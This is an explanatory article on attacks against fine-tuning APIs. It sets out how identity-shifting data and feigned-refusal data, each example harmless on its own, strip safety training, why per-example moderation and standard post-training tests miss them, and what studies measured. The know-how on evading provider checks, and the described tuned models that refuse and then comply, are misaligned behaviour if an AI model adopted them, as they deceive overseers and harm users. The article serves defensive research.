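# Role Prompts and Feigned Refusals in Malicious Fine-Tuning Data

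## How does fine-tuning through a provider work, and who checks the data?

Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained language model on a small set of examples. Customers use it to make the model better at one job or to give its answers a particular style, and companies such as OpenAI, Microsoft and Google sell it as a service. The customer uploads a file of examples through a fine-tuning API, and the provider trains a private copy of its model on them. The customer can then send requests to that copy but never receives its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. The ordinary uses Google lists include sorting text into categories, summarising in a fixed format and chatting as "a persona, role, or character".

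A customer can use the same service to undo the model's safety training, so providers screen the data customers upload. Two published kinds of malicious training data still get past such screens because no single example in them is harmful. Identity-shifting data give the model an obedient role, while feigned-refusal data train it to state a refusal and then comply. Why these attacks work depends on what the training rewards, and where a provider might catch them depends on who checks the data and when.

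### Refusals and the training behind them

OpenAI's 2023 system card for GPT-4 describes two stages of training. A GPT model first learns to predict the next word in a very large body of internet text. It is then trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare outputs and the training favours the ones they prefer. Predicting internet text does not specifically train a model to refuse harmful requests, so developers use the second stage to teach it to decline requests such as one for working malware.

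Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, say that safety training uses thousands or millions of examples. They also point out that developers designed this training for a fixed model that the public can only prompt, so it doesn't account for customers who change the model by fine-tuning it. The model's tendency to refuse is stored in the same weights as its grammar and tone of voice, with no separate protection, and the customer's training changes those weights.

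### What the model learns from an example

Each example in the uploaded file is a short conversation with three fields. The system field holds the system prompt, which comes first and tells the model what role to play and what rules to follow. The user field holds a request, and the assistant field holds the answer the customer wants the model to give. An airline's example might contain an instruction to act as its booking assistant, a question about changing a flight, and a polite two-sentence reply.

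Supervised fine-tuning adjusts the weights until the model is more likely to give the answers in the file. Qi and colleagues write the objective like this:

$$\min_{\Delta\theta} \; \sum_{i=1}^{m} -\log p\,(a_i \mid s_i, u_i;\ \theta + \Delta\theta)$$

Here *m* is the number of examples, and *s*, *u* and *a* are the system prompt, the user message and the answer in each. The starting weights are θ, and Δθ is the change training makes to them. The penalty, −log *p*, is zero if the model is certain to produce the wanted answer, 0.69 if it would do so half the time, and 4.6 if it would do so one time in a hundred. A model writes an answer piece by piece, so the penalty for a whole answer is the sum of the penalties for its pieces, each calculated given the prompt and the pieces before it.

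The vertical bar in the formula means "given": the model learns to produce the answer given that prompt. Honest customers want this conditioning. For example, when OpenAI announced fine-tuning for GPT-3.5 Turbo in August 2023, it described a model that always responds in German when a prompt asks for German. But a dataset can tie any behaviour to a prompt in the same way, including answering requests the model used to refuse.

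The formula also has no term for how the model answers requests that aren't in the file, or for keeping its refusals, so any refusals that survive the training are a by-product.

Fine-tuning files can be very small. OpenAI, which is winding down its fine-tuning service, accepts as few as 10 examples and suggests starting with 50 (*Supervised fine-tuning*). Google recommends at least 100 to 500 (*Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning*). A short file is therefore not suspicious by itself, and neither is one that gives the model a character to play.

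### Where the provider can step in

A provider can try to prevent harm when it receives the data, during training, before the customer can use the fine-tuned model, and while the customer is using it.

In August 2023 OpenAI announced that it screened fine-tuning data with its Moderation API, an automatic classifier of harmful text, and a second moderation system built on GPT-4. Its current customer guide describes tests of the trained model but doesn't mention file screening, though complaints on the company's developer forum indicate that the screening continued. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, a 2025 post, a customer quotes a rejection notice saying that the file had "too many examples that violate OpenAI's usage policies" or tried to create outputs that would violate them. The customer reports that the public moderation classifier had flagged none of the entries, even at a very strict threshold,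 and that the same file had been accepted for GPT-3.5. *Public Moderation API Passed, But Fine-Tuning File Still Rejected* describes a similar experience. Nobody outside OpenAI can check whether these files were clean, so the rejections may have been false alarms. Either way, OpenAI seems to check files with something other than the public classifier, and the notice's mention of outputs suggests that the check considers what the data would train a model to do as well as how many examples break the rules.

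*Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, written when GPT-4o was the newest model Microsoft's customers could tune, describes Microsoft's screen in more detail. Before training starts, an automatic check looks for violence, sexual content, hate and unfairness, and self-harm. If it finds any of these above a set severity, the job fails, the customer gets a message naming the categories, and Microsoft doesn't charge for the run. The check seems to be per-example moderation, which scores each example alone, though Microsoft doesn't specify this. Even when screening works, Qi and colleagues note, the provider has to inspect data that a customer may regard as private or as a trade secret.

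The provider keeps the weights and chooses the training method. When Qi and colleagues ran their tests in 2023, OpenAI let customers set only the number of epochs, or passes through the data. Google now lets them set the number of epochs, a multiplier on the size of each training step, and the size of the adapter, which determines how many parameters the training can adjust. Qi and colleagues proposed that closed services also mix their own safety examples into every customer's file.

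**The trained model.** OpenAI tests each finished model in 13 categories, including advice on illegal acts, instructions for self-harm, and hate. Each category has a pass threshold. If too many test answers fail in any category, OpenAI blocks the model from deployment and tells the customer which categories it failed. Microsoft simulates a conversation with the new model and checks it for the same four kinds of harm as in the data, using thresholds that customers cannot change. Google's guide describes an optional quality evaluation, with fluency as its example. This evaluation is for the customer's use and does not block deployment. It is unclear from the guide whether Google also tests tuned models for safety itself.

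Tests of this sort can miss harmful behavior because a model that has learned to misbehave given a certain prompt may behave well without it. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) gave a standard set of harmful requests to models they had deliberately corrupted through OpenAI's API, and many looked relatively safe. The harm appeared once the researchers prompted the models as the training data did, with its system prompt, trigger phrase or cipher. A provider that never reads the training file for this purpose won't know to use those prompts. But it has what it needs to find them, since it holds the dataset, the original model and the tuned model, the same access that Egler and colleagues assume a defender has. A dataset audit uses this access to review the training data as a whole and sometimes to question the trained model as well.

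**The model in use.** Microsoft filters prompts and answers in real time for both tuned and standard models. A separate system looks for recurring signs of abuse and can select a sample of a customer's traffic for review, usually by other AI models but by employees where necessary. Some customers can get approval to opt out of human review. Google also runs automatic classifiers on the use of its models and may log a customer's prompts if the classifiers detect something suspicious. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* lists safety classifiers, cybersecurity checks and monitoring for misalignment, but doesn't single out tuned models. All of these safeguards operate outside the model. Google's *Safety and content filters* describes the company's filters as a barrier against harmful output that doesn't directly influence how the model behaves. Fine-tuning can't weaken such a filter because it isn't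 in the weights, but the filter can't restore the model's lost refusals either, and any harmful output it fails to recognise reaches the user.

Microsoft logs only the verdict of its safety evaluations, deployable or not deployable, and customers can delete the files they uploaded. A reviewer who becomes suspicious months later may have little left to read, so it makes sense to review the data carefully before the model is deployed.

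### Three levels of risk

Qi and colleagues sorted dangerous fine-tuning data by how visible the danger is. To measure the damage from fine-tuning, they wrote 330 harmful requests, 30 for each of 11 uses that Meta's or OpenAI's policies prohibit, and had GPT-4 score every answer from 1 to 5. The harmfulness rate is the share of requests whose answers scored 5, the worst score. They used GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat. The classification is less dated than the percentages, which describe 2023 models that have long been superseded.

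At the first level, the data are openly harmful, pairing harmful requests with answers that comply. In tests on 330 requests, fine-tuning on ten such examples raised the harmfulness rate of GPT-3.5 Turbo from 1.8% to 88.8% and that of Llama-2 from 0.3% to 50%. A competent content filter could in principle stop such data because the harm is explicit.

The second level is implicitly harmful data, in which each example looks innocuous but the set as a whole teaches the model to put obedience first. Qi and colleagues built one such dataset, identity-shifting data, and models trained on it answered most of the harmful requests. The feigned-refusal pattern, which other researchers published later, also belongs at this level. Qi and colleagues expected a cat-and-mouse game in which better filters push attackers towards data with fewer and fewer visible signs of harm.

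The third level is benign fine-tuning, in which the customer means no harm and may never find out that the training made the model less safe. After one pass through Alpaca, a popular public collection of instructions and answers, the rate for GPT-3.5 Turbo rose from 5.5% to 31.8%. After Dolly, a similar collection, it rose from 4.5% to 23.9%. (The starting figures differ because each dataset came with its own system prompt.) The rate for Llama-2 rose less, to 16.1% after Alpaca and 12.1% after Dolly.

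The levels describe the data, not the person who uploads it. Qi and colleagues point out that an attacker could search for an innocent dataset that happens to do a lot of damage, and nothing in the file would then distinguish the attacker from an honest customer. They conclude in a policy brief for Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024), that detecting "harmful" training data is not enough.

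When applied to fine-tuning data, "toxic" describes the data's effect on a model trained on them, whereas in content moderation it describes wording, such as slurs and threats. A fine-tuning dataset can therefore be toxic even if a reader who checked every line would find nothing objectionable.

### Counting catches and false alarms

Two further measures apply to the checks rather than to the models. The detection rate is the share of malicious fine-tuning jobs that a check flags, and the false positive rate is the share of legitimate jobs that it flags by mistake. The two need to be read together, because a check that flags every job has a perfect detection rate but also a 100% false positive rate. Egler and colleagues use an AI agent as an auditor. It gives each job a risk score from 0 to 10, and any job at or above a chosen threshold counts as adversarial. A lower threshold catches more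 attackers but also stops more honest customers.

Even a small false positive rate can give a provider far more false alarms than real detections. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 jobs in 10,000 are malicious and that a check flags 50% of the malicious jobs and 1% of the legitimate ones. It would stop 10 malicious jobs and about 100 legitimate ones.

Benign fine-tuning can also make a model less safe, which makes an auditor's errors harder to count. Egler and colleagues attribute part of their auditor's error to such cases, where the auditor detected the loss of safety. These count as false positives because the customer meant no harm, but a provider deciding whether to release the model might still want the warning.

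## What are the two patterns, and what did tests of them find?

Both patterns grew out of jailbreaks that people were already using on chatbots. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to answer a request it would normally refuse, and two kinds were well known by 2023. One asks the model to play a character without rules, such as "DAN", a persona that users invented for ChatGPT. The other gets the model to start its answer with words of agreement, which makes it more likely to comply. Qi and colleagues say that both kinds inspired their identity-shifting data. The feigned-refusal pattern also uses a special instruction and a phrase of agreement, but the agreement comes after a refusal.

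A jailbreak prompt affects only the conversation it appears in, and developers can train a model to resist it. Fine-tuning lets a customer train the model to comply with one instead. In the notation above, the attacker keeps the system prompt *s* the same in every example, makes each request *u* harmless, and writes answers *a* that follow the pattern. After training, the attacker keeps the system prompt and sends harmful requests. Egler and colleagues classify both patterns as "prompt-based jailbreaks" because the prompt causes the jailbreak, but only in a model trained to respond to it.

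### Identity-shifting data

Identity-shifting data train a model to be obedient by using a prefix, a fixed instruction that gives the model a new identity. Qi and colleagues wrote ten examples by hand. In five, the user asks about the new identity and the model describes itself as obedient. In the other five, the user makes an ordinary request, such as for an explanation of gravity, and the model agrees in a set phrase before answering. None of the examples contains offensive or sensitive words.

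Many honest datasets also give the model a role. *Picky LLMs and Unreliable RMs* (2025), a study of safety after instruction tuning, distinguishes these roles from malicious ones by their purpose. A customer with medical data tells the model that it is a medical professional because this improves its medical answers, and a customer with travel data makes it a tourist guide. The identity that Qi and colleagues invented has no subject or job, and concerns only how the model should treat instructions. The study describes ordinary role-play as natural and benign, but finds that it still carries some risk. A reviewer therefore learns little from seeing that a file assigns a role, and more from checking whether the role fits the task in the rest of the file.

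### The feigned-refusal pattern

Kazdan and colleagues (2025) reported in *No, of Course I Can!* that training a model to voice a refusal or safety concern and then comply can make it answer harmful requests.

Egler and colleagues rebuilt the attack to test their auditing agent. Their version has 1,000 examples adapted from HelpSteer, a public Nvidia dataset, all with the same system prompt, which instructs the model to talk about safety policy first and then answer as helpfully as it can. The requests in the examples are ordinary, so the safety talk serves no purpose there. The model learns to follow a refusal with a real answer. When the attacker later asks for something harmful, the tuned model declines in its first lines and then provides it, so anyone who read only those lines would think the safeguards were working.

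### The 2023 test

Qi and colleagues tested identity-shifting data with the same 330 harmful requests, which cover 11 categories, including malware, fraud, physical harm and violations of privacy. GPT-4 scored each answer using the request, the developer's usage policy and a scoring guide. An answer scored 5 only if it broke the policy and did what the user had asked, so a model that stopped refusing but only rambled would not have scored highly.

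Four of the authors checked the judge by scoring 400 answers themselves. Their scores had a rank correlation of 0.84 with GPT-4's. Agreement on whether an answer was harmful at all had a Cohen's kappa of 0.79, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa was only 0.54 for the exact score, which decides the harmfulness rate. Small differences between rates therefore don't mean much, but the differences in this test were large.

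| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama-2-7b-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Identity-shifting, 10 examples | 0% → 87.3% | 0% → 72.1% |
| Openly harmful, 10 examples | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| Openly harmful, 100 examples | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |

The table gives the harmfulness rate before and after training. Ten examples with no harmful content raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate almost as much as a hundred harmful requests with harmful answers.

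The comparison slightly favors the harmless-looking identity-shifting data, because the table shows the worst result from several runs of different lengths. These data were slower to work on GPT-3.5 Turbo, where a short run raised the rate to only 7.3%. When Qi and colleagues trained that model for equally long on ten examples of each kind, the rate reached 49.1% with the identity-shifting data and 88.8% with the openly harmful data. On Llama-2, the identity-shifting data had the larger effect, raising the rate to 72.1%, compared with 50% for the openly harmful data.

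A second set of requests gave similar results. On AdvBench, a public list of 520 harmful instructions, GPT-3.5 Turbo complied 86.9% of the time after training on identity-shifting data and 85.0% after training on 100 openly harmful examples. For Llama-2, the figures were 93.9% and 95.6%. These figures come from a cruder method, which searches for stock refusal phrases and counts an answer as harmful if it finds none. Qi and colleagues give examples of its errors. In one, the user asked for an article linking vaccines to autism, and the method counted the model's answer as harmful because it contained no apology, though the article concluded that there was no link. In another, the model gave instructions for a cyberattack and added that such attacks are illegal, and the method counted the answer as a refusal.

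The second error would be a serious problem in a test of the feigned-refusal pattern. Every answer in a successful attack contains a refusal, so counting refusal keywords could make a thoroughly compromised model appear safe. A useful test has to cover the whole answer.

The identity-shifting data also made GPT-3.5 Turbo worse at ordinary tasks. Its score on MT-Bench, a test of general ability scored from 1 to 10, fell from 8.00 to 6.62, while training on 100 openly harmful examples lowered it only to 7.46. The drop makes the model less useful to an attacker, but it was still about as capable as Llama-2-13b-chat, a larger version of the Llama model in the test, which scores 6.65.

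### The same instruction without the training

The role instruction alone might have caused these results. If so, they would show an ordinary jailbreak rather than an effect of fine-tuning.

Qi and colleagues ruled this out by giving the same instruction to the models before fine-tuning. Neither model gave any answer that scored 5, which is why the table shows starting rates of 0%. The prompt was the same before and after, so the training must account for the difference. The instruction often triggered the models' safeguards, which led the researchers to suspect that OpenAI had trained its model to resist this kind of role-play. If it had, fine-tuning on ten examples was enough to overcome that resistance.

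An audit by Egler and colleagues repeated this control on a later version of GPT-3.5 Turbo and added the reverse case, testing the trained model without the role instruction. With the role instruction, the untrained model gave harmful answers to 0% of the test requests and the trained model to 84%. With an ordinary system prompt, the trained model's rate was 10%. Most of the damage therefore requires both the training and the instruction, although some appears without the instruction.

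The feigned-refusal pattern depends even more on its prompt. In another audit, a trained GPT-4.1 gave harmful answers to 31.33% of requests when given the instruction from its training data, and to 0.67% when given an ordinary one. There is less evidence about how the untrained model responds to the training instruction, because the published excerpt includes only one exchange, a request for a phishing email. Untrained GPT-4.1 followed the format by refusing first, but then refused again where the answer should have been, while the trained model wrote the email.

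Each percentage comes from a single audit and counts every answer judged harmful, not only those with the worst score. The 84% is consistent with the 2023 result but doesn't precisely replicate it.

Another objection is that fine-tuning itself might weaken a model's safety, whatever data is used. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) tested this with Dolly, one of the ordinary datasets that Qi and colleagues had used. The researchers trained a model on its own answers to Dolly's questions, so that it went through fine-tuning without learning much new. Safety improved after one pass through the data and ended slightly below where it began, a far smaller loss than Dolly's original answers caused. The content of the data seems to matter much more than the process of fine-tuning, at least for ordinary data.

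### What about newer models?

Both patterns still seem to work on models newer than GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2, which date from 2023, but the evidence is patchy.

Egler and colleagues tested the feigned-refusal pattern on GPT-4.1, which dates from April 2025. They tested the identity-shifting data on its own only on GPT-3.5 Turbo. For GPT-4.1, those examples were a small part of a larger and otherwise ordinary dataset. The researchers checked that every attack worked before they included it, so GPT-4.1 was vulnerable to both patterns to some degree. The difference between the 31% for feigned refusals on GPT-4.1 and the 84% for identity-shifting data on GPT-3.5 Turbo doesn't show that models are becoming more resistant, because both the model and the attack changed.

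Newer results on openly harmful data come from open models, whose weights anyone can download. Goel, Maji and Mazumder (2026), in *Learning to Stay Safe*, fine-tuned five small models from the Phi, Llama and Qwen families on 300 harmful examples. Attack success rose from between 0.3% and 8.7% to about 97% for all five. Newer models of this size are therefore still easy to corrupt by fine-tuning, but this result doesn't show whether data in which every example looks harmless would have the same effect.

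Testing the paper's proposed defence required an attack that worked well enough to be worth stopping. The results without the defence are therefore better read as what can happen than as what usually happens. None of the models in these tests is close to the strongest systems of 2026, and the tests give no rate for those systems.

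## Why can harmless-looking examples weaken a model's refusals?

Neither identity-shifting data nor feigned-refusal data include answers to harmful requests, so training on them must weaken refusals by changing something that ordinary and harmful answers share. The best-supported candidate is the opening of the answer, which is a set phrase of agreement in identity-shifting data and a refusal in feigned-refusal data.

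### How an opening steers the rest of an answer

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. If *x* is the whole prompt and *y* the answer, the quantity that fine-tuning increases splits into one term per token:

$$\log p(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log p(y_t \mid x,\ y_{<t})$$

Here *y*ₜ is the token at position *t*, and *y*₍<ₜ₎ is the part of the answer before it. Each token depends on the earlier ones, which the model can't go back and change. An answer that starts with "I apologize" therefore tends to continue differently from one that starts with "Sure".

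The effect on safety is easier to see if we sort answers to harmful requests by their openings. Let *R* be an opening that refuses, *A* one that agrees, and *H* a harmful answer:

$$P(H) = P(R)\,P(H \mid R) + P(A)\,P(H \mid A)$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model opens with a refusal 99% of the time, and that harmful content follows 1% of its refusals and 95% of its agreements. About 2% of its answers are then harmful. If training cuts the share of refusing openings to 5% and changes nothing else, about 90% of the answers become harmful. Training can also reach about 90% by leaving the openings unchanged and raising the chance of harmful content after a refusal from 1% to 90%. Identity-shifting data mainly work in the first way and feigned-refusal data in the second.

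### Safety training mostly changes the first few tokens

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argue in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that safety training mostly teaches a model how to begin its answers, which they call shallow safety alignment. In their extreme example, a model gives the first token of a harmful answer a probability of zero, so it would appear perfectly safe in an ordinary test, but it would complete the answer with certainty if that token were already there.

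They studied the base and aligned versions of two small open models, Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B. A base model has only learned to predict text, and an aligned model has also had safety training. On the 330 harmful requests from the 2023 tests, the aligned Llama began 96.1% of its answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and the aligned Gemma began 96.7% with "I am unable".

The researchers then began the base models' answers with such openings and let the models continue. Without an opening, the base Llama gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests and the base Gemma to 85.4%. With "I apologize, but I cannot", the rates fell to 2.1% and 1.0%. "I apologize" alone was less effective, reducing both rates to about 14%. The base models had never been trained to refuse, but their training text included many examples of people saying they won't help and then not helping. Safety training can therefore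 work by making a few refusing words more likely, leaving the rest of the model's behaviour almost unchanged.

To find out whether the aligned models had taken this shortcut, Qi, Panda and colleagues compared each one with its base model on the text of 330 harmful answers. At each position, they calculated the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models' predictions for the next token, which is zero when the predictions are identical and grows as they differ. The divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later, so once a harmful answer has begun, the aligned model continues it much as the base model would. The researchers confirmed this by supplying the beginnings of harmful answers. The aligned Llama almost never answered such requests on its own, but it produced harmful content 42.1% of the time when given the first five tokens of an answer and 57.0% of the time when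 given the first forty.

Their explanation is that safety training rarely gives a model practice in stopping halfway through a harmful answer. People who write example answers don't usually start helping with a crime and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, the model is rewarded for its own answers, and once it has learned to open with a refusal, it rarely writes a harmful beginning it would need to recover from.

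### Why so little training can do so much

Fine-tuning changes the weights most in response to tokens the model rated unlikely, because tokens it already rated highly likely carry almost no penalty. Qi, Panda and colleagues trained the aligned Llama on 100 openly harmful examples and measured the penalty and the gradient, which determines how strongly training changes the weights, at each token position. Both were largest over the first few tokens, where the model rated a refusal likely but the training examples complied. The model's predictions also changed most at these positions. The harmfulness rate rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two updates to the weights, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six.

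The requests in identity-shifting data are ordinary ones that the model would have agreed to anyway, so they create no such direct conflict. But the data teach the model a fixed way of agreeing. If the model carries this habit over to a harmful request, it starts by agreeing instead of refusing and continues from there. Qi, Panda and colleagues have some causal evidence for this account. When they limited how much training could change the first few tokens of the model's responses, identity-shifting data did far less damage.

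### Three stages of a refusal

*No Two Devils Alike* (Leong, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) divides a refusal into three stages: the model recognises that the request is harmful, begins its answer in a refusing tone, and then completes the refusal without adding anything unsafe. The paper examines which stages fail after training on openly harmful data and which after training on identity-shifting data.

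Leong and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on ten examples of each kind. On GPT-4's scale of 1 to 5, the original model averaged nearly 1 and both trained models about 4.5. They chose versions with similar scores to compare, so that differences inside the models wouldn't simply reflect one being more badly damaged than the other.

To study recognition, the researchers used probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal state. The model processes text in layers, and at each layer it represents a token as a long list of numbers. The researchers averaged these numbers over harmful requests and subtracted the average over harmless ones. The result is a direction, and a request's position along it indicates how harmful the request looks at that layer. They built the probes on the original model and then applied them to the trained ones.

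In the original model, the probes clearly separated harmful requests from harmless ones from about the 14th layer onward. In the model trained on openly harmful data, they still did so in the middle layers, but their accuracy dropped sharply after the 19th. In the model trained on identity-shifting data, the probe results closely matched those from the original, so that model still represents harmful requests as harmful even though it answers them.

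Openly harmful data shifted the model's internal representations much more for harmful requests than for harmless ones, while identity-shifting data shifted both by about the same amount. One would expect this because identity-shifting data contains no harmful requests and changes how the model responds to requests in general.

For the second stage, Leong and colleagues looked at the model's scores for possible first tokens. Lowering a token's score by 1 divides its odds against an unchanged token by about 2.7. The score for "Sorry" fell by 10.3 after openly harmful training, which divides its odds by roughly 30,000, and by 5.1 after identity-shifting training, which divides them by roughly 160. Across all the tokens whose scores fell, most of them typical of refusals, the average drops were 7.0 and 3.9. Among tokens whose scores rose, the average increase was about 4 in both models. In the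 identity-shifted model, scores rose most for fragments that fit the phrase of agreement it had been trained to use. The last layers raised these scores enough to overwhelm the refusal signal from earlier layers.

The results so far fit the shallow account well, since the model still recognises harm but starts its answer differently. The third stage fits less well. Leong and colleagues took refusals written by the original model, cut them off at various lengths and had the trained models continue them. If fine-tuning had damaged only the opening, a supplied refusal should have made the answers safe, as it did with the base models. But even with a 50-token refusal supplied, the trained models still gave unsafe answers about half as often as they did without one. The identity-shifted model generally did worse than the other, although none of its training examples had contained a refusal. Adding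 a system prompt that called for safe answers helped only a little.

Fine-tuning therefore seems to have weakened a tendency that the base models had even without safety training, which is to complete a refusal once it has begun. The comparison isn't exact, because the two studies used different requests and judges, and Leong and colleagues examined only one model. But it suggests that changes to the opening of a response explain only part of the damage, even for identity-shifting data.

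### When a refusal no longer predicts a safe answer

The feigned-refusal pattern targets the third stage. Supplying a refusal made the base models safer because, in ordinary text, help usually doesn't follow a refusal. Training examples that refuse an ordinary request and then answer it in full teach the model to expect help after a refusal. In the formula above, *P*(*R*) stays high while *P*(*H* | *R*) rises.

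When the trained model gets a harmful request, it may open its answer as the original model would have. The answers differ later, where safety training had changed little. A defence that protects only the opening therefore preserves a part that the attacker had no need to change. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) notes that the refuse-then-comply data of Kazdan and colleagues get past defences that act only on the first tokens.

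This supports the claim that safety training is shallow, since a model trained to refuse throughout an answer should be harder to make comply after its first sentence. It also suggests that a model can be unsafe even if it starts by refusing. Starting with a refusal did keep models safe in the base-model tests, but those models had learned about refusals from ordinary text, and a customer who can train the model can change what follows a refusal.

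The evidence for this mechanism is more indirect than for identity-shifting data, because neither the token measurements nor the probes covered feigned refusals. The best support is the exchange published by Egler and colleagues in which only the trained GPT-4.1 followed its refusal with real help. Training may have changed what comes after the refusal, but a single exchange can't establish that.

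### Safety can fall without any malicious data

An explanation of the two patterns should also fit benign fine-tuning, which has no obedient role and no feigned refusals. In the 2023 tests, one pass through Alpaca or Dolly made both models less safe. Qi and colleagues also used LLaVA-Instruct, a public dataset, to train Llama-2 to discuss images, and the model's harmfulness rate rose from 0% to 18.8%. Malware, economic harm, fraud and political campaigning were among the categories where safety fell most, for both models and all the datasets.

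Qi and colleagues offered two possible causes. The model might forget its safety training as it learns something new, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Or training that rewards only helpfulness might upset the balance between being helpful and avoiding harm.

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) suggest a more specific explanation. An aligned model usually opens ordinary answers with a pleasantry such as "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", whereas many datasets go straight to the answer. The model gives these direct openings a low probability, so the first updates greatly change how it begins its answers, and its refusals may be lost along with the pleasantries. The researchers tested Llama-2 on two ordinary tasks, summarising chat conversations and turning questions into database queries, and most of the damage came within the first ten updates. On the summaries, the harmfulness rate rose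 from 1.5% to 22.1% in ten updates and only to 25.5% after more than 600. On the database queries, it reached 13.6% after ten updates and 14.9% at the end.

The researchers present this as a hypothesis, but another of their experiments supports it. When they repeated the training with smaller updates at the start, the rate after training on the summaries was 3.8%, compared with 23.4% in a standard run. The smaller updates did not help with openly harmful data, where the rate stayed at about 89%. For identity-shifting data, they reduced the rate from 79.5% to 44.8%. Part of the harm from identity-shifting data may therefore be the same accidental harm that honest customers cause, with the rest coming from what the model learns from the data.

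Not every model loses its refusals this easily. Gemma's rate began at 1.8% and never exceeded 2.9% after standard training on the summaries, the database queries or a set of maths problems. Identity-shifting data, however, raised it from 0% to 83.6%. Forgetting alone would not easily explain this difference.

The format of the answers also affects how much training weakens refusals. *Picky LLMs and Unreliable RMs* had another model rewrite the answers in a medical dataset as structured lists without changing their meaning. Llama-3 gave unsafe responses to 15.34% of harmful questions after training on the original answers, but only 4.50% after training on the rewritten ones. The model also predicted the rewritten answers better, with the average training penalty falling from 1.23 to 0.55. The researchers think this is because structured answers resemble what these models learned to write in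 earlier training. This fits the idea that data the model predicts poorly do more damage, but lists aren't always safe. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* cites a 2024 finding that ordinary examples with lists, bullet points or mathematical formats tend to be the most harmful.

*DataShield* (2026) found that benign fine-tuning leaves a model's ability to recognize harm intact but makes the model more compliant overall. Leong and colleagues had found much the same with identity-shifting data. In this respect, identity-shifting data act more like an ordinary dataset than a collection of harmful answers, which makes it harder to distinguish the attack from a customer's honest mistake.

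### Does the new identity cause the effect?

Qi and colleagues designed their data on the theory that a model with an obedient identity would put obedience first. But the data introduce a new identity and a fixed phrase of agreement together, so the attack's success doesn't show which of them weakened the model's refusals.

Several results suggest that identity is only part of the cause. Alpaca and Dolly weakened refusals without an obedient identity, although they did less damage. Xie and colleagues report in *Attack via Overfitting* (2025) that shuffling the examples weakens the identity-shifting effect, which suggests that the dataset's composition matters as well as identity. The changes that Leong and colleagues measured in the first tokens suggest that the phrase of agreement also contributes.

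Tests of the role instruction give mixed evidence about whether the model takes on a new identity. When Leong and colleagues tested their Llama-2 models without the system prompts from training, the harmfulness scores hardly changed. But when Egler and colleagues removed the role instruction from GPT-3.5 Turbo, its harmful answers mostly disappeared. The instruction clearly mattered for GPT-3.5 Turbo, but a model can learn to agree whenever it sees a certain instruction without taking on a new identity in any deeper sense. The Llama-2 result doesn't rule out identity either, because the training answers also describe the new identity and the models could have learned it from them.

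Ordinary role-play data provide a cleaner test because they assign a role without demanding obedience. *Picky LLMs and Unreliable RMs* trained three open models on medical questions with and without an instruction to act as a medical professional, and on questions about Singapore with and without an instruction to act as a tourist guide. The table gives the share of 5,000 harmful questions that each model answered unsafely.

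| Training data | Llama-3 | Mistral | Qwen2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.44% | 16.00% | 4.12% |
| Medical, no role | 13.92% | 40.32% | 13.44% |
| Medical, with role | 15.34% | 41.16% | 11.12% |
| Singapore, no role | 4.10% | 21.74% | 4.44% |
| Singapore, with role | 5.42% | 25.66% | 5.06% |

Adding the role changed the rates by less than four percentage points and made Qwen2 slightly safer on the medical data. The choice of dataset mattered much more. The role had a larger effect when the researchers disguised the harmful questions with known jailbreak techniques. Llama-3's rate was then 77.30% after medical training without the role and 95.82% with it. So an ordinary role can make a model easier to attack, but it produces far less general obedience than identity-shifting data do.

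One result in the same study supports the identity explanation. GPT-4 wrote the Singapore answers, and about 15% of them included a reminder such as "as a language model". The researchers trained models on two plain-prose rewrites of this dataset, one with these reminders and one without. Llama-3 answered 3.06% of the harmful questions unsafely after training with the reminders and 39.32% without them. The rates were 24.00% and 37.98% for Mistral, and 4.34% and 5.78% for Qwen2. The researchers conclude that the reminders reinforce the identity the model acquired in safety training.

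Another possible explanation is that Llama-3 lost the habit of refusing rather than its sense of being an AI system. The reminders usually came with an apology or a statement that the model couldn't help, typically because it lacked recent information, so removing them also removed many of the examples of the model declining. The answers with these reminders looked a little like feigned refusals, because the model declined and then said something useful, but the refusals were honest. Asked about this month's events, the model would say that it didn't know and then describe the kind of events that usually take place. In a feigned refusal, the model goes on to give what it has just declined to give.

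Together, the results favour a learned habit of agreeing as the main cause, with the new identity acting at least partly as a cue for it. But they don't show that the identity matters only as wording. *Picky LLMs and Unreliable RMs* found that adding a role barely changed the training penalty, so the role can't affect safety by making the data more surprising overall. The researchers suspect that the added role disturbs the one a model learned in safety training, but they say how this happens is "still mysterious for now".

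## Why do content filters pass these examples?

Before training, a content filter checks the text the customer uploads, and that text is harmless in both patterns. The damage appears only in the trained model, whatever the mechanism.

### What a moderation classifier computes

A moderation classifier takes one text and returns a score for each of several kinds of harm, such as violence or hate. A high score means that the text resembles the harmful texts in the classifier's own training data. The operator chooses a threshold and flags any text that reaches it. If *h*(*x*) is the highest score for an example *x*, and τ is the threshold, the number of flags in a file *D* of *m* examples is

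$$N(D) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbf{1}\,[\,h(x_i) \ge \tau\,]$$

where the bracket counts as 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The provider rejects the file if *N* is too large.

What the provider needs to know is how much more harmful the model will be after training. If *H* is the harmfulness rate, θ the original weights and Δθ the change that training on the file makes to them, that quantity is

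$$H(\theta + \Delta\theta) - H(\theta)$$

The first formula adds up a score for each example, and that score doesn't depend on the other examples in the dataset. An explanation of gravity gets the same score in a school publisher's dataset as in identity-shifting data. The second formula depends on Δθ, which all the examples produce together. Even a classifier that judged every text correctly would therefore fail to measure the examples' combined effect.

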